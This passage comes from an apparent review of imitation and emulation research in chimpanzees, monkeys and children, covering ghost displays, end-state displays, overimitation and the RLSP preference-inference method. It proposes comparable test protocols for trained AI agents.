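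However, a chimpanzee that wants a grape for itself can use the display without any of this. The lone chimpanzees, which all opened the Slide-box, fit this explanation, and so do the macaques.

A learner might see a goal in a ghost display by imagining that somebody is moving the objects. Subiaul and colleagues had proposed that children learn from ghost displays this way, but how much agency a child attributed to the computer didn't predict whether the child learned.

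Removing the demonstrator may also make the results harder for the observer to understand. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* concludes from the ghost studies that seeing someone act helps observers learn the consequences of more elaborate actions. For example, if a stick rises and pokes a block by itself, the observer may not realise that the stick can be picked up. Seeing the demonstrator's hand would make that clear, whatever the observer thought about the demonstrator's goal.

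A ghost display can remove evidence of a goal, but the experiments don't show that this is why learners fail. None of them varied the evidence of a goal while holding constant the difficulty, whether the learner had company, and how familiar the learner was with the display. The floating-peanut experiment came closer because it kept a person with an apparent goal and used an action the chimpanzees couldn't copy.

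### A ghost test for the room with two switches

Nobody appears to have published a ghost test of a trained AI agent, so the following protocol is a proposal.

The room needs a second pad. With only one, an agent trained to deliver the block would do so whether or not it had seen a display, much as the apes opened the push-or-pull box. The pads are in the north and south corners of the far side. In each training episode, only one pad earns a point, and a visible demonstrator uses that one, which gives the agent a reason to watch. Children may copy an arbitrary choice without this incentive, but we can't assume that an agent trained by reward will.

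The test then goes as follows:

1. Record a demonstrator pressing the dead switch and the live switch and carrying the block to the north pad. Make a similar recording for the south pad.
2. Keep the agent behind a window that overlooks the whole room, and replay one of the recordings. For a ghost display, delete the demonstrator from what the agent observes and leave the objects' movements unchanged. Give no reward during the replay, because the agent might learn from that instead, as the macaques could.
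3. Reset the room and let the agent act alone. Record whether it delivers the block and which pad it uses first.
4. Clear the agent's memory of the episode before running the next one.

Some of this is easier in a simulator than with apes. The ghost display and the full demonstration can use exactly the same recording. Clearing the agent's memory before each trial makes every response a first response, so the agent's own successes can't gradually replace what it saw. However, a thousand episodes with one network still test only one subject, just as a thousand trials with one chimpanzee would, so the experimenter should train several networks.

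The table gives idealised predictions for how often four kinds of agent would try the demonstrated pad first. In the condition without a demonstration, the experimenter picks a pad at random to count as the demonstrated one.

| Condition | Copies the partner's path | Infers the partner's goal | Learns from the objects' movements | Learns from the objects, but only in company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
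| Full demonstration | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ghost display | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Ghost display with an idle demonstrator | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| No demonstration | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Agents that copy paths and agents that infer goals should respond to a ghost display in the same way, because both depend on seeing a partner. The exception is a goal-inferring agent that attributes the movement to a hidden partner. The test can therefore show whether an agent learns from objects or from partners, but it can't by itself show whether the agent learned a goal or a procedure. To test that, the experimenter could give a full demonstration and then block the demonstrated path. An agent that copies the path should get stuck, while one that inferred the goal should go around the obstacle.

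An agent that passes the ghost test may be repeating the block's movement or aiming for its final position. Starting the block in a different place on the agent's turn would help show which it is doing.

### Why a capable agent might fail

In training, the switches and the block moved only when somebody handled them. A block that floats through a doorway is unlike anything the network has encountered, so the network's response may be more or less arbitrary. The four-year-olds without practice had a similar problem with the flashing borders.

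It is hard to give an agent practice with objects that move by themselves without teaching it how to respond to them, though. The agent will learn to use their movements if doing so earns points, and to ignore them if they never predict anything useful. A reasonable compromise is to add doors on timers and blocks on conveyor belts to other training tasks, where they sometimes matter, but keep them out of the room with two switches. Testing agents with and without this experience would also be useful, since a large difference would suggest that the ghost test mainly measures familiarity.

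In a ghost display, an agent trained to track partners, as MEDAL-ADR was, may also have nothing to attend to. MEDAL-ADR learned to continue from memory whenever the expert vanished, so an invisible demonstrator might prompt it to start acting before it had learned anything.

Deleting the expert from MEDAL-ADR's world would not create a ghost display, because the spheres don't move when the expert enters them. An experimenter could instead make the spheres light up in the correct order. This would be very close to the children's picture task, but the agent would know no more about what the lights meant than the children knew about the borders.

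The idle demonstrator may affect agents and animals differently. Its presence might calm a squirrel monkey or encourage it to explore, but an agent doesn't need calming unless training has given it a similar need. An agent that has learned to watch partners may watch the idle demonstrator and miss the block's movement. Worse performance with the idle demonstrator than with the plain ghost display would suggest this.

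A researcher could test whether the agent registered the display by training a probe to read the block's final position from the agent's memory. If the probe can read the position after a full demonstration but not after a ghost display, the agent probably failed to register what happened in the ghost display. If the probe can read it in both cases, the agent may have registered the result without using it.

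The test can also be too lenient. An ape that sees a door slide still has to work out how to move it, because it could use a hand, a foot or a stick. But if a simulated agent has only a "press" command, hiding the demonstrator doesn't hide which action to use. A ghost display hides the action only if the agent has several ways to move the block, such as carrying, pushing and kicking it.

### Training on recordings without actions

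A developer could train an agent on ghost displays instead of showing them to a finished agent. State-only recordings contain the successive states of the world but not the commands that produced them. They usually still show the demonstrator's body, so they count as ghost displays only if someone removes it too.

A network can learn from such recordings in at least two ways. In one, a second network predicts which command would turn each state into the next, and the agent learns to imitate those predictions. The predictions supply the actions missing from the recordings. If the dead switch goes down, the second network will predict "press", and the agent will learn to press it.

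The other way is to reward the agent for making its own room resemble the recording. If the room has to match at every moment, the agent earns reward for pushing the dead switch down, because the switch went down in the recording. If only the final moment has to match, pressing the switch earns nothing. Whether the agent keeps making the useless press would therefore mostly reflect the developer's scoring rule, and we would learn little about the agent from it.

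Showing a ghost display to a trained agent tests what it learns within an episode. State-only training produces a new policy, which the developer can then test in rooms with no display. Training this way also largely avoids the problem of unfamiliarity, because a new network has no previous experience that conflicts with the display.

If the pad stays in the same corner in every training recording, someone has to move it afterwards to find out whether the agent is heading for the pad or the corner. This is true even if the demonstrator has been removed from the recordings.

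### How well the design transfers

Success on the ghost test would mean much the same for an agent as for an ape. If the agent has more than one way to move the block and favours the demonstrated pad after a ghost display, it must have learned from the objects.

An ape's failure on a ghost test isn't very informative, and an agent's would be even less so. An ape has spent years watching things fall, roll and swing, while an agent may never have seen an object move by itself. The test is therefore most useful for agents that have trained in worlds where objects move by themselves and that choose the right pad after a full demonstration. MEDAL-ADR would be a poor choice for the first ghost test because its spheres never moved during an episode.

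## End-state displays: the result without the steps

A ghost display shows how the objects moved, but an end-state display shows only the result. The learner finds the block already on the pad, as a chimpanzee might find cracked nutshells in the forest. This gives the learner even less information for guessing what anyone wanted or working out how to produce the result.

### Chimpanzees, children and a plastic tube

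Josep Call, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello separated results from actions in an experiment published in 2005. They built a tube that could open in two places: the caps came off the ends, or the tube broke in the middle. Fifty chimpanzees each had three minutes with a closed tube. Beforehand, they had one of four experiences:

- 13 watched another chimpanzee open two tubes.
- 12 watched another chimpanzee try to open a tube that the researchers had glued shut.
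- 12 found two open, empty tubes in a cage.
- 13 saw nothing.

Most of the chimpanzees opened the tube even without a display, so the displays could affect only where and how they opened it. Those that had found open tubes tended to open theirs in the same place, while those that had watched failed attempts tended to use the other place. Few copied the demonstrator's movements. Of the ten that succeeded after a full demonstration, only two used the action they had seen.

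The researchers see two equally plausible explanations for the switch to the other place. The chimpanzees may have understood that the demonstrator wanted the tube open and chosen a better method, or they may have learned only that the tube didn't open where the demonstrator was pulling.

The researchers gave smaller tubes to 48 children aged two and a half, with an adult as the demonstrator. Children who had seen the adult handle the tube, whether or not the adult opened it, opened it more often than children who had found open tubes or seen nothing. Those who watched the adult also copied the adult's movements closely. Of the 15 who bent or twisted the tube, 14 used the movement they had seen.

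Seeing open tubes helped the children less than watching an adult try and fail to open one, even though the open tubes showed that opening was possible. Call and his co-authors conclude that the children understood what the adult was trying to do. This conclusion is reasonable, but an adult tugging at a cap also shows children where to tug, and the children may not have connected the open tubes on the floor with the one in their hands.

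### Completing a failed attempt

*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) reports the failed-attempt experiment described earlier. Meltzoff gave 40 infants 20 seconds with each of five unfamiliar objects. The tasks included hanging a loop on a prong and lowering a string of beads into a cylinder. Infants who saw the adult succeed completed an average of 3.8 of the five tasks, and those who saw only failed attempts completed 4.0. The averages were 1.2 for infants who saw no demonstration and 1.0 for infants who saw the adult handle the objects without attempting the tasks.

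In most of these failed attempts, however, the objects came very close to their final arrangement. The beads crossed the rim of the cylinder before falling outside it, so an infant might have seen where they could go without thinking about the adult.

In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) tested this explanation with copies of the same objects. In one new condition, the experimenter showed an object, put up a screen, completed the task behind it and then revealed the result. In another, he held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds. The table gives the share of tasks that infants completed in two experiments with ten infants per group. A dash means the experiment didn't include that condition.

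| What the infants saw | Completed within 20 seconds | Completed as the first action |
|---|---|---|
| The full act | 76%, 70% | 60%, 62% |
| A failed attempt | 54%, 44% | 32%, 24% |
| Only the start and the end | 48%, 39% | 26%, 16% |
| The parts held close together | –, 48% | –, 28% |
| Unrelated handling | 25%, – | 12%, – |

The doubts mentioned earlier come from the finding that, within 20 seconds, infants who hadn't seen an attempt did about as well as those who had. Huang and colleagues also argue that infants who had understood the adult's intention should have completed the task at once, but most of the infants' first actions after a failed attempt were something else.

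The groups were small, though. In the first experiment, infants who saw the start and end did not do significantly better than those who saw unrelated handling, so the display may not have helped them. Bellagamba and Tomasello found in 1999 that 18-month-olds completed fewer tasks after seeing only the end state than after seeing failed attempts. Their infants didn't see the starting state, which may explain the difference.

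Meltzoff's second experiment is harder to explain by the movement of objects. Sixty more infants watched either a person's hands or a pair of mechanical pincers slip off the ends of a dumbbell-shaped toy. Afterwards, 60% of those who had watched the person pulled the toy apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the pincers. The toy also stays in one piece throughout a failed attempt, so its movements reveal little about the result. But Meltzoff used the pincers only with this toy. Using them with the beads and the loop would show whether seeing a nearly finished arrangement is enough for infants to produce the result.

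### The floating peanut

For apes, the larger problem is often finding the means. In the floating-peanut task, a peanut lies out of reach at the bottom of a narrow upright tube. An ape can get the peanut by carrying water in its mouth and spitting it into the tube until the peanut floats to the top.

Tennie and colleagues worked with chimpanzees that had not solved the tube task unaided. Five of 13 succeeded after watching another chimpanzee spit water into the tube, and 3 of 14 succeeded after watching a person pour water in from a bottle. Both groups did significantly better than before the demonstrations. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, so emulation is enough to explain both results. With groups this small, however, a real benefit from seeing the spitting could have gone undetected. Both groups saw the water going in, so it remained unclear whether finding a tube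 already full would work as well.

Ebel, Schmelz and colleagues (2019), in *Innovative problem solving in great apes*, tested an end-state display with 24 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Kenya. The tube was opaque, so a chimpanzee that added water couldn't see the peanut rising. Each chimpanzee first had two ten-minute sessions with no display. In the next two, it found a full tube with a peanut floating on top, took the peanut, and then faced a dry tube with another peanut inside. In the last two, it first watched a person fill the tube from a bottle.

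| Display | Got the peanut from the dry tube | Added any water |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Full tube | 1 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Person pouring | 0 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

The successful chimpanzee, Jane, kept adding water even though she had never seen anyone put water in the tube and couldn't see that it was working. Ebel and colleagues consider this the first evidence, "albeit weak", that a chimpanzee can anticipate the effect of the water.

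The weakness comes from a floor effect. When nearly every animal fails in every condition, success rates can't differ much between conditions, whatever the displays teach. If each chimpanzee had a 4% chance of success in any pair of sessions, regardless of the display, there would be a 38% chance that all 24 would fail in the first pair. On the other hand, apes in earlier research that solved the task unaided did so in their first or second session, whereas Jane succeeded in her fourth. But every chimpanzee saw the full tube after the sessions with no display, and eating a peanut from the tube may have made Jane keener to get another.

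A different group of chimpanzees and bonobos had slightly more successes with a clear tube. Two of 24 solved the task with no display, and 2 of 21 did after finding a full tube. One of 20 succeeded after pulling a string that seemed to turn on a tap and fill the tube, and none of 20 did after the experimenter worked the tap. These numbers are again too small to rank the displays.

A third experiment helps to explain the failures. Seven of ten apes that had solved the task with a clear tube then solved it with an opaque one, so the opaque tube is manageable for an ape that already knows what to do. The chimpanzees in Kenya presumably wanted the peanut too, but most of them probably never thought of spitting, so their failure doesn't show that they ignored the result.

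### Working backwards from one state

A computer can be programmed to draw conclusions from a finished state without reproducing it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged the places they use to suit themselves. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is intact, people have probably been walking around it.

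Their algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. A robot enters a room where a person called Alice has been acting for some time, and uses the state of the room to estimate what she wants:

1. The algorithm describes each state by features, such as the number of broken vases. It represents Alice's preferences as a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum measures how much she likes the state.
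2. For a given set of weights, it works out how Alice would probably have acted, assuming that she usually picks actions that serve her preferences well.
3. It considers every sequence of actions and states, of a given length, that could have ended in the observed state. Adding up their probabilities gives the probability of the observed state.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the observed state more probable, and repeats the process from step 2.

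The third step uses this sum:

P(observed state | weights) = Σ P(history | weights), over all histories that end in that state

The robot then combines these weights with its instructions. If Alice told it only to go to the purple door, it should now go there without breaking the vase.

Suppose half of the shortest routes across a room would break a vase. The vase has a 0.5 chance of surviving each crossing if Alice doesn't care about it, and a 0.95 chance if she does. An intact vase therefore favours the explanation that she cares by a factor of 1.9 after one crossing and about 25 after five. If the vase stands in a corner that Alice would never walk through, it survives either way, so the robot can't learn from the intact vase whether she cares about it.

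Shah and colleagues saw this last problem in one of their small simulated rooms, where a robot using RLSP broke a vase that was far from Alice's route. When the algorithm wasn't given Alice's starting point, it accounted for routes that would have taken her past the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

RLSP did well in the other tests. After seeing two apples in a basket that had started empty, it learned to harvest apples without being told to. It also avoided stepping on a moving toy train. A simpler method, which penalised any change from the observed state, immediately stepped on the train and broke it, because this kept the train in the same place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, since a preference for one position didn't help to explain the scene. So preserving or reproducing a state can be quite different from working out what somebody wanted about it.

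The inference can still go partly wrong. In another room, the train was running and one of two batteries was gone. RLSP concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and also, wrongly, that she disliked having batteries around, because the two preferences would have led to nearly the same behaviour. The robot did correctly keep the train powered.

RLSP also needs a lot of information besides the final state. The researchers supplied the features and the rules of each simulated world, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Without those rules, the robot couldn't tell which parts of the scene Alice had caused. It must also assume how long she was there. Two apples in a basket suggest that she was interested in apples if she had only a few moments, but that she didn't care much about them if she had 100 steps.

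*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the method to physical skills in simulation. The new version, Deep RLSP, learned to balance fairly well from a single snapshot. Jumping was harder, probably because a balancing robot looks much the same from one moment to the next, while a snapshot of a jump doesn't show how the jump began. From one snapshot of a simulated cheetah in mid-air, Deep RLSP learned to hop erratically. With ten snapshots its jumps were slightly bigger, and with 50 they were fairly close to the original.

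Two more recent papers use longer records of behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) presents a method that learns from sequences of observations or states, with or without the actions, and doesn't assume that people choose their actions in any particular way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves guarantees for inferring an agent's goal from the states it visits and the actions it takes while it is still learning. Neither addresses the harder problem of inferring a goal from one finished state.

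### Block on the pad, or pad covered?

The battery problem also arises in the room with two switches. Suppose the block is the only movable object, and the learner finds it on the pad. The demonstrator may have wanted the block there, or may have wanted the pad covered by anything. With either goal, they would have left the block on the pad, say, 90% of the time. If the two goals seemed equally likely beforehand, they still do, by the same Bayesian calculation as before. Showing this result a hundred more times wouldn't help, because each display supports both goals equally.

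The experimenter can separate them with a second room where they should lead to different results. This room has a loose chair right beside the pad, and the block starts on the near side of the wall. The same demonstrator acts out of sight, and the learner sees the room before and after. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the learner finds | Probability if the goal is "block on the pad" | Probability if the goal is "pad covered" | Chance that the goal is "block on the pad" |
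|---|---|---|---|
| First room: block on the pad | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Second room: block on the pad | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Second room: chair on the pad, block not moved | 0.02 | 0.85 | 2% |

Either result in the second room nearly settles whether the learner picked up a goal or only a procedure. But the learner needs to see the starting state to know that the demonstrator passed up an easier option.

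To test whether a learner could and does infer this, the experimenter can adapt the earlier test in which the block is gone and only the chair remains. One group first finds the block on the pad beside a loose chair, and the other finds it beside a chair bolted to the floor. Every learner then gets a loose chair and no block. A goal emulator should put the chair on the pad only if it saw the chair bolted down earlier, while a learner that just recreates the final scene should do the same thing in both groups.

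### An end-state test for agents

Nobody appears to have published this kind of test on a trained AI agent, so the following protocol is a proposal. It reuses the two-pad room from the ghost test, where the agent learned from full demonstrations to use whichever pad the demonstrator used. The wall now also has a hatch, which the agent has learned to use in other rooms. The agent must be able to follow instructions.

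1. Brick up the doorway, leave the hatch open, and tell the agent which pad to use. Repeat this to measure how often it succeeds. If it rarely does, choose an easier route before going on.
2. Clear the agent's memory. Show it the room through a window with the block in its starting place, close a shutter, move the block to one of the pads, and open the shutter again.
3. Reset the room, with the doorway bricked up and the hatch open. Let the agent act without instructions or reward, and record where it first delivers the block.
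4. Repeat the test with no display, and then with a display followed by an instruction to make the room match what the agent saw.

Blocking the doorway matters because the agent may have learned a fixed routine for each pad, and seeing a block on the south pad could trigger the routine for that pad. With the doorway closed, that routine fails.

The first step provides what the chimpanzee experiments lacked. An experimenter can't tell a chimpanzee to make the peanut float, and teaching it to do so would spoil the test. An agent with fixed weights and a cleared memory keeps nothing from the check. Its failures then have different explanations, depending on what it can do when told:

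| Told which pad to use | Told to match the scene | Only shown the scene | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | It can't find or use the other route |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | It can't work out from the scene what to do |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | It doesn't treat the scene as something to bring about |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | It can use a result without seeing the steps |

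Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time when told which pad to use. If it chose pads at random, it would successfully use the displayed one 40% of the time. A score of 60% after the display would be half the possible improvement. But if the agent succeeded only 10% of the time when told, random choice would give 5%, which leaves almost no room for the display to help, as in the floating-peanut problem.

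### Agents that pass by construction

Developers often train an agent by giving it a goal state, sometimes as a picture, and rewarding it for reaching that state. An agent trained this way could pass this test by treating a picture of the block on the south pad as an instruction. Its success would show that the training worked, but the agent needn't have inferred anything about a demonstrator. Shah and colleagues distinguish these chosen goal states from the states their robot encounters, which nobody selected as a target.

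The training proposed for the room with two pads avoids this problem. As in the ghost test, it gives the agent a reason to track which pad somebody used, but it never rewards the agent for matching finished scenes. If the agent then succeeds after an end-state display, it has applied what it learned from demonstrations to a kind of evidence that was not in its training.

With that training, agents should be better subjects than apes for testing whether a learner can use a result without the steps, because the experimenter can separately check that the agent is able to produce the result. The design can't reveal a goal unless the experimenter also varies what the demonstrator could have done. Comparing the bolted chair with the loose one does this, and it is informative even for an agent trained on pictured goals, because matching a picture never required that agent to consider why somebody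 had left the chair alone.

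## Clear and opaque boxes: whether useless steps are dropped

Experiments with clear and opaque boxes show the learner every step, whereas ghost and end-state displays hide what the demonstrator did. The box experiments test whether the learner drops steps it can see are useless. Dropping them suggests that it is pursuing the result. Keeping them is only weak evidence that it learned a procedure without the goal, because people often keep useless steps even when they know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

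### A box with a useless hole

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) built two copies of a puzzle box, one clear and one opaque. Each had a hole in the top covered by a bolt and a hole in the front covered by a small door. Food lay in a sloping tube behind the front hole. A tool pushed into the top hole hit a barrier and could not reach the food.

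A person tapped the bolt with a metal rod, removed the bolt and pushed the rod into the top hole. She then opened the front door and used the rod to pull the food out. Only the actions at the front were necessary. With the clear box, the learner could see the barrier stop the rod. The food was out of sight in both boxes, so the learner couldn't simply aim for it.

Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda were tested, half starting with the opaque box and half with the clear one. Each watched three demonstrations before its first turn and one more before each of two further turns. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, they did the same with the other box. Sixteen Scottish nursery children aged three and four went through the same procedure, with a sticker as the reward. The table shows the median percentage of tool insertions that went into the useless top hole.

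| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box used the top hole much less once they could see inside. Practice doesn't explain the change, because the chimpanzees that started with the clear box ignored the top hole from their first turn. Most of them kept ignoring it when the box was opaque, presumably because they remembered the barrier. The children used the top hole about equally often in every condition.

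Horner and Whiten also checked whether the chimpanzees had the knowledge this explanation requires. In one test, the chimpanzees chose between two rakes, only one of which would touch the food when pulled. In another, a transparent barrier blocked one of the rakes. The chimpanzees typically chose correctly 80% of the time in the first test and 75% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers worried that the children were copying to please the experimenter. In a pilot study, other children had told her they thought the game was about copying, and were eager to show her how well they could copy. So in the main experiment, she told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then left the room while a hidden camera recorded them. They still copied the useless steps, and most even put the bolt and door back before calling her in, leaving no visible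 sign of what they had done.

### Where to act or how to act

Horner and Whiten concluded that chimpanzees imitate when they can't see how a device works and emulate when they can. Tennie and colleagues dispute the evidence for imitation. Chimpanzees naturally push sticks into holes, so they may have learned only where to do it, not the action itself. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation*, also notes that great apes spontaneously use sticks to get rewards, and that studies reporting imitation in apes have tended to use familiar actions.

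Some evidence suggests that the chimpanzees copied finer details of the method. The door could either lift or slide, and chimpanzees that had seen it lifted typically lifted it 96% of the time, compared with 33% for those that had seen it slide. But they may have been copying how the door moved rather than how the hand moved. They did not match the demonstrated method for the bolt, which most of them bypassed by poking the rod through a gap behind it. The children matched the demonstrated method almost perfectly for both the bolt and the door.

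The objection weakens the claim that the chimpanzees imitated, but not the finding that they dropped a useless step. They could drop it just by knowing which hole mattered, without considering what the demonstrator wanted.

### Who copies useless steps

Researchers have since found overimitation in many groups of people. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* states that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children do, and cites studies that found no overimitation in chimpanzees or orangutans. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, include bonobos among the apes that drop steps they recognise as useless. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of overimitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, so a wish to satisfy a researcher can't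 fully explain it.

The habit of copying useless steps isn't equally strong everywhere. In *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, Berl and Hewlett (2015) used a clear box to test Aka hunter-gatherers, both children and adults, and children of the neighbouring Ngandu farmers in the Central African Republic. A man from the learner's own community demonstrated four useless steps and two necessary ones. Among those who then got the reward, 60% of the Aka children used none of the useless steps, compared with 15% of the Ngandu children and 11% of the Aka adults.

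These percentages are rough because they come from 15 Aka children, 13 Ngandu children and about ten adults. But they contrast sharply with earlier studies of British children using similar boxes. No three- or five-year-old in those studies relied mainly on emulation, even though that is an easier standard to meet than avoiding every useless step. However, studies of San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia had found about as much overimitation as among children in Brisbane.

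Berl and Hewlett suggest that the Aka emphasis on autonomy and equality may make children less inclined to defer to an adult's method. Aka children may also be more used to objects whose workings they can see. The Aka adults copied more useless steps than the children did, but they are unlikely to have understood the box less well.

### Why people keep the useless steps

One explanation is that children may mistakenly assume that whatever an adult does on purpose is necessary, even when they can see no reason for it. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls this the causal confusion account. A related idea is that beginners do well to copy everything and remove the mistakes later. This is risky because, as *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* points out, a demonstrator may be inefficient through habit, error or inexperience.

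Other explanations are social. Children may treat the useless step as a norm, like clinking glasses before drinking. Or they may copy it because they want to be like the demonstrator and belong to the same group. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* notes that children copy differently depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a social convention.

Schleihauf and Hoehl tested how much affiliation matters by giving five-year-olds a reason to dislike the demonstrator. The children saw one adult tear up another's drawing, and a third adult comfort the victim. Either the culprit or the helper then showed them how to get a marble out of a clear box with a magnetic rod, but first she clapped, pushed a lever, tapped the rod against her palm and pressed a button, none of which was necessary. The children could get the marble out however they liked, and both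 adults left the room.

Children who saw no demonstration performed an average of 0.6 of the four useless steps. The average was 1.6 after the culprit's demonstration and 2.1 after the helper's, but the difference between these two could be due to chance. Children therefore copied even someone they had reason to dislike, and did so when nobody was watching, which is hard to explain by affiliation alone.

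The other adult then took out a marble without any useless steps, and the children had another turn. The averages fell to 1.0 for children who had first watched the culprit and 1.2 for those who had first watched the helper. This suggests that many children had assumed the steps mattered, or hadn't thought about it. Only the helper group still performed the useless steps significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration, but the helper and culprit groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Earlier research found that children keep copying after seeing a shorter method if the original demonstrator stays in the room, which fits the affiliation account better.

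Schleihauf and Hoehl propose that both kinds of explanation are right at different times. Children first copy anything that looks as if it could work, with little thought. Once they know of another way, they consider whether they have a social reason to keep copying. In line with this, children were much more likely to copy the steps that touched the box than the clapping and tapping (an estimated 56% compared with 10%).

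Pressing the button is much better evidence of copying than pushing the lever. 3 of 28 children (11%) pressed the button without a demonstration, and 45 of 61 (74%) did after one. Half of the children who saw no demonstration pushed the lever, and only 57% did after seeing an adult push it.

All of these explanations are compatible with understanding the goal. A child can know that the point is to get a marble and still press the button because they believe it matters, think it is polite, or want to be like the adult who pressed it. Horner and Whiten suspect that the children in their study copied partly because they thought the demonstrator's actions were intentional. In an earlier study, three-year-olds left out a useless step when the demonstrator said "Oops" after it. Attention to what somebody meant to do can make a learner copy more, as in the simulation by Lopes and colleagues.

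### When the demonstrator's hands are full

*Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002) first reported the experiment in which an adult switches on a lamp with her forehead. The experiment varies whether her hands are free or holding a blanket, rather than whether the mechanism is visible. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király argue that infants copy a new method only if it looks like the most rational one available. All the infants also tried the lamp with their hands, so those who used their heads were not limited to one method.

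Later experiments had mixed results. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports the same difference as the original, but the difference disappeared when infants had a chance to get used to the blanket beforehand. Perhaps the blanket had distracted them. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports no difference in two experiments with 63 infants, but also describes an earlier replication with 34 infants that did find one.

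| Experiment | Copied when hands were free | Copied when hands were occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 69% | 21% |
| Replication with 34 infants | 65% | 24% |
| *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* | 71% | 29% |
| The same study, with infants used to the blanket | – | 73% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46% | 46% |

Unlike the original demonstrator, the adult in the experiments by Heimann and colleagues didn't shiver or say she was cold, so the infants may not have realised why her hands were covered. But Heimann and colleagues mention another study that found the effect in 12-month-olds without any spoken explanation, when the adult's hands were tied to the table.

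Markus Paulus and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2011. An infant leaning forward to touch the lamp usually puts its hands on the table for support, so it may copy more readily when the adult's hands are on the table too. Infants copied most when the adult's hands were on the table, including when each hand rested on a ball. They copied less when she held her hands in the air, although she could have used them. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that these results have other possible explanations.

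The reasoning behind the experiment is sound, but covering or moving the hands also changes where the infant looks and how closely its posture matches the adult's. A version of the test for an AI agent should include a control in which the scene changes just as much but the demonstrator's easier option remains available. For example, the same warning light could come on in both conditions, with the easier option locked in only one.

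### A two-by-two test for agents

The following proposed protocol suits an agent that can run commands on a computer and read program code. The agent's task is to file a report in an archive. It receives a log of an earlier session in which somebody ran command A and then command B, after which the report was in the archive.

The tool has four versions, and the log is the same for all four. In two versions, A is useful because B rejects any report that A hasn't processed. In the other two, A is useless because it changes nothing that B needs. The agent can read the source code in one version of each kind but not in the other. Readable code corresponds to the clear box and hidden code to the opaque one.

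Each run uses one version and starts with the agent's memory cleared. Otherwise, an agent that had already read the code might behave like the chimpanzees that saw the clear box first. The table shows what three kinds of agent would do.

| Agent | A useful, code readable | A useless, code readable | A useful, code hidden | A useless, code hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the code to decide | Runs A | Skips A | Runs A | Runs A |
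| Copies the log | Runs A | Runs A | Runs A | Runs A |
| Always tries the shortest route | Skips A | Skips A | Skips A | Skips A |

Horner and Whiten's extra step was useless in both boxes. Adding versions where that step, A, is useful reveals whether an agent skips it regardless of the code, perhaps because its training rewarded short solutions. The hidden versions look identical until the agent has acted, so it should run A equally often in both. If it doesn't, something other than the code, such as a file name, has revealed whether A is useful.

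The experimenter needs to confirm that the agent knows when A is useless. One way is to give the same code to a fresh copy of the agent and ask what would happen if it ran only B, since asking during the test might draw attention to the shortcut. The check should cover several tools, some of which need A and some of which don't, because varying the set-up makes it harder to pass by habit. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes a task in which an animal has to push food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. Capuchin monkeys can eventually succeed by trial and error without seeming to understand why their method works. The code should also be in the agent's prompt, because an agent that never opens the file is in effect facing an opaque box.

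Running A must cost something. Suppose filing the report earns 10 points, running A costs 1 point, and the agent has only one attempt. If p is the probability that the agent gives to A being necessary, its expected scores are:

running A and B: 10 − 1 = 9

running B alone: 10 × (1 − p)

The agent should skip A only if p, the chance that A matters, is below 10%. With the code hidden, it might reasonably put p at 50%. Skipping A would then be worth 5 points on average, so copying the log is the better choice. With the code readable, p might fall to 2%, which makes skipping worth 9.8 points on average and the better choice. If running A didn't reduce the agent's score, any doubt about whether A matters would justify running it, and we would learn very little from seeing the agent do so.

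The limit of one attempt matters for the same reason, since an agent that can try again loses little by running B alone first. The experimenter should also check that the points affect the agent's choices, for example by testing whether it picks the one that uses fewer points when it has two equally good tools and no log to copy.

The instructions should ask for the result without asking the agent to follow the log, for example, "File this report. A log of an earlier session is attached. You can do it however you like." A language model may still treat the log as an instruction, much as the children in the pilot study assumed they were playing a copying game. Two more conditions can help detect this, one that tells the agent to copy the log and one that tells it to file the report using as few points as possible. If the agent skips A only when told to save points, it evidently knew enough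 to skip it but took the log as the expected way to do the job.

A final group of runs should have no log, because agents may run A without having seen anyone do so, just as children pushed the lever without a demonstration. Neutral command names help, because a command called "validate" might seem worth running whatever its code does.

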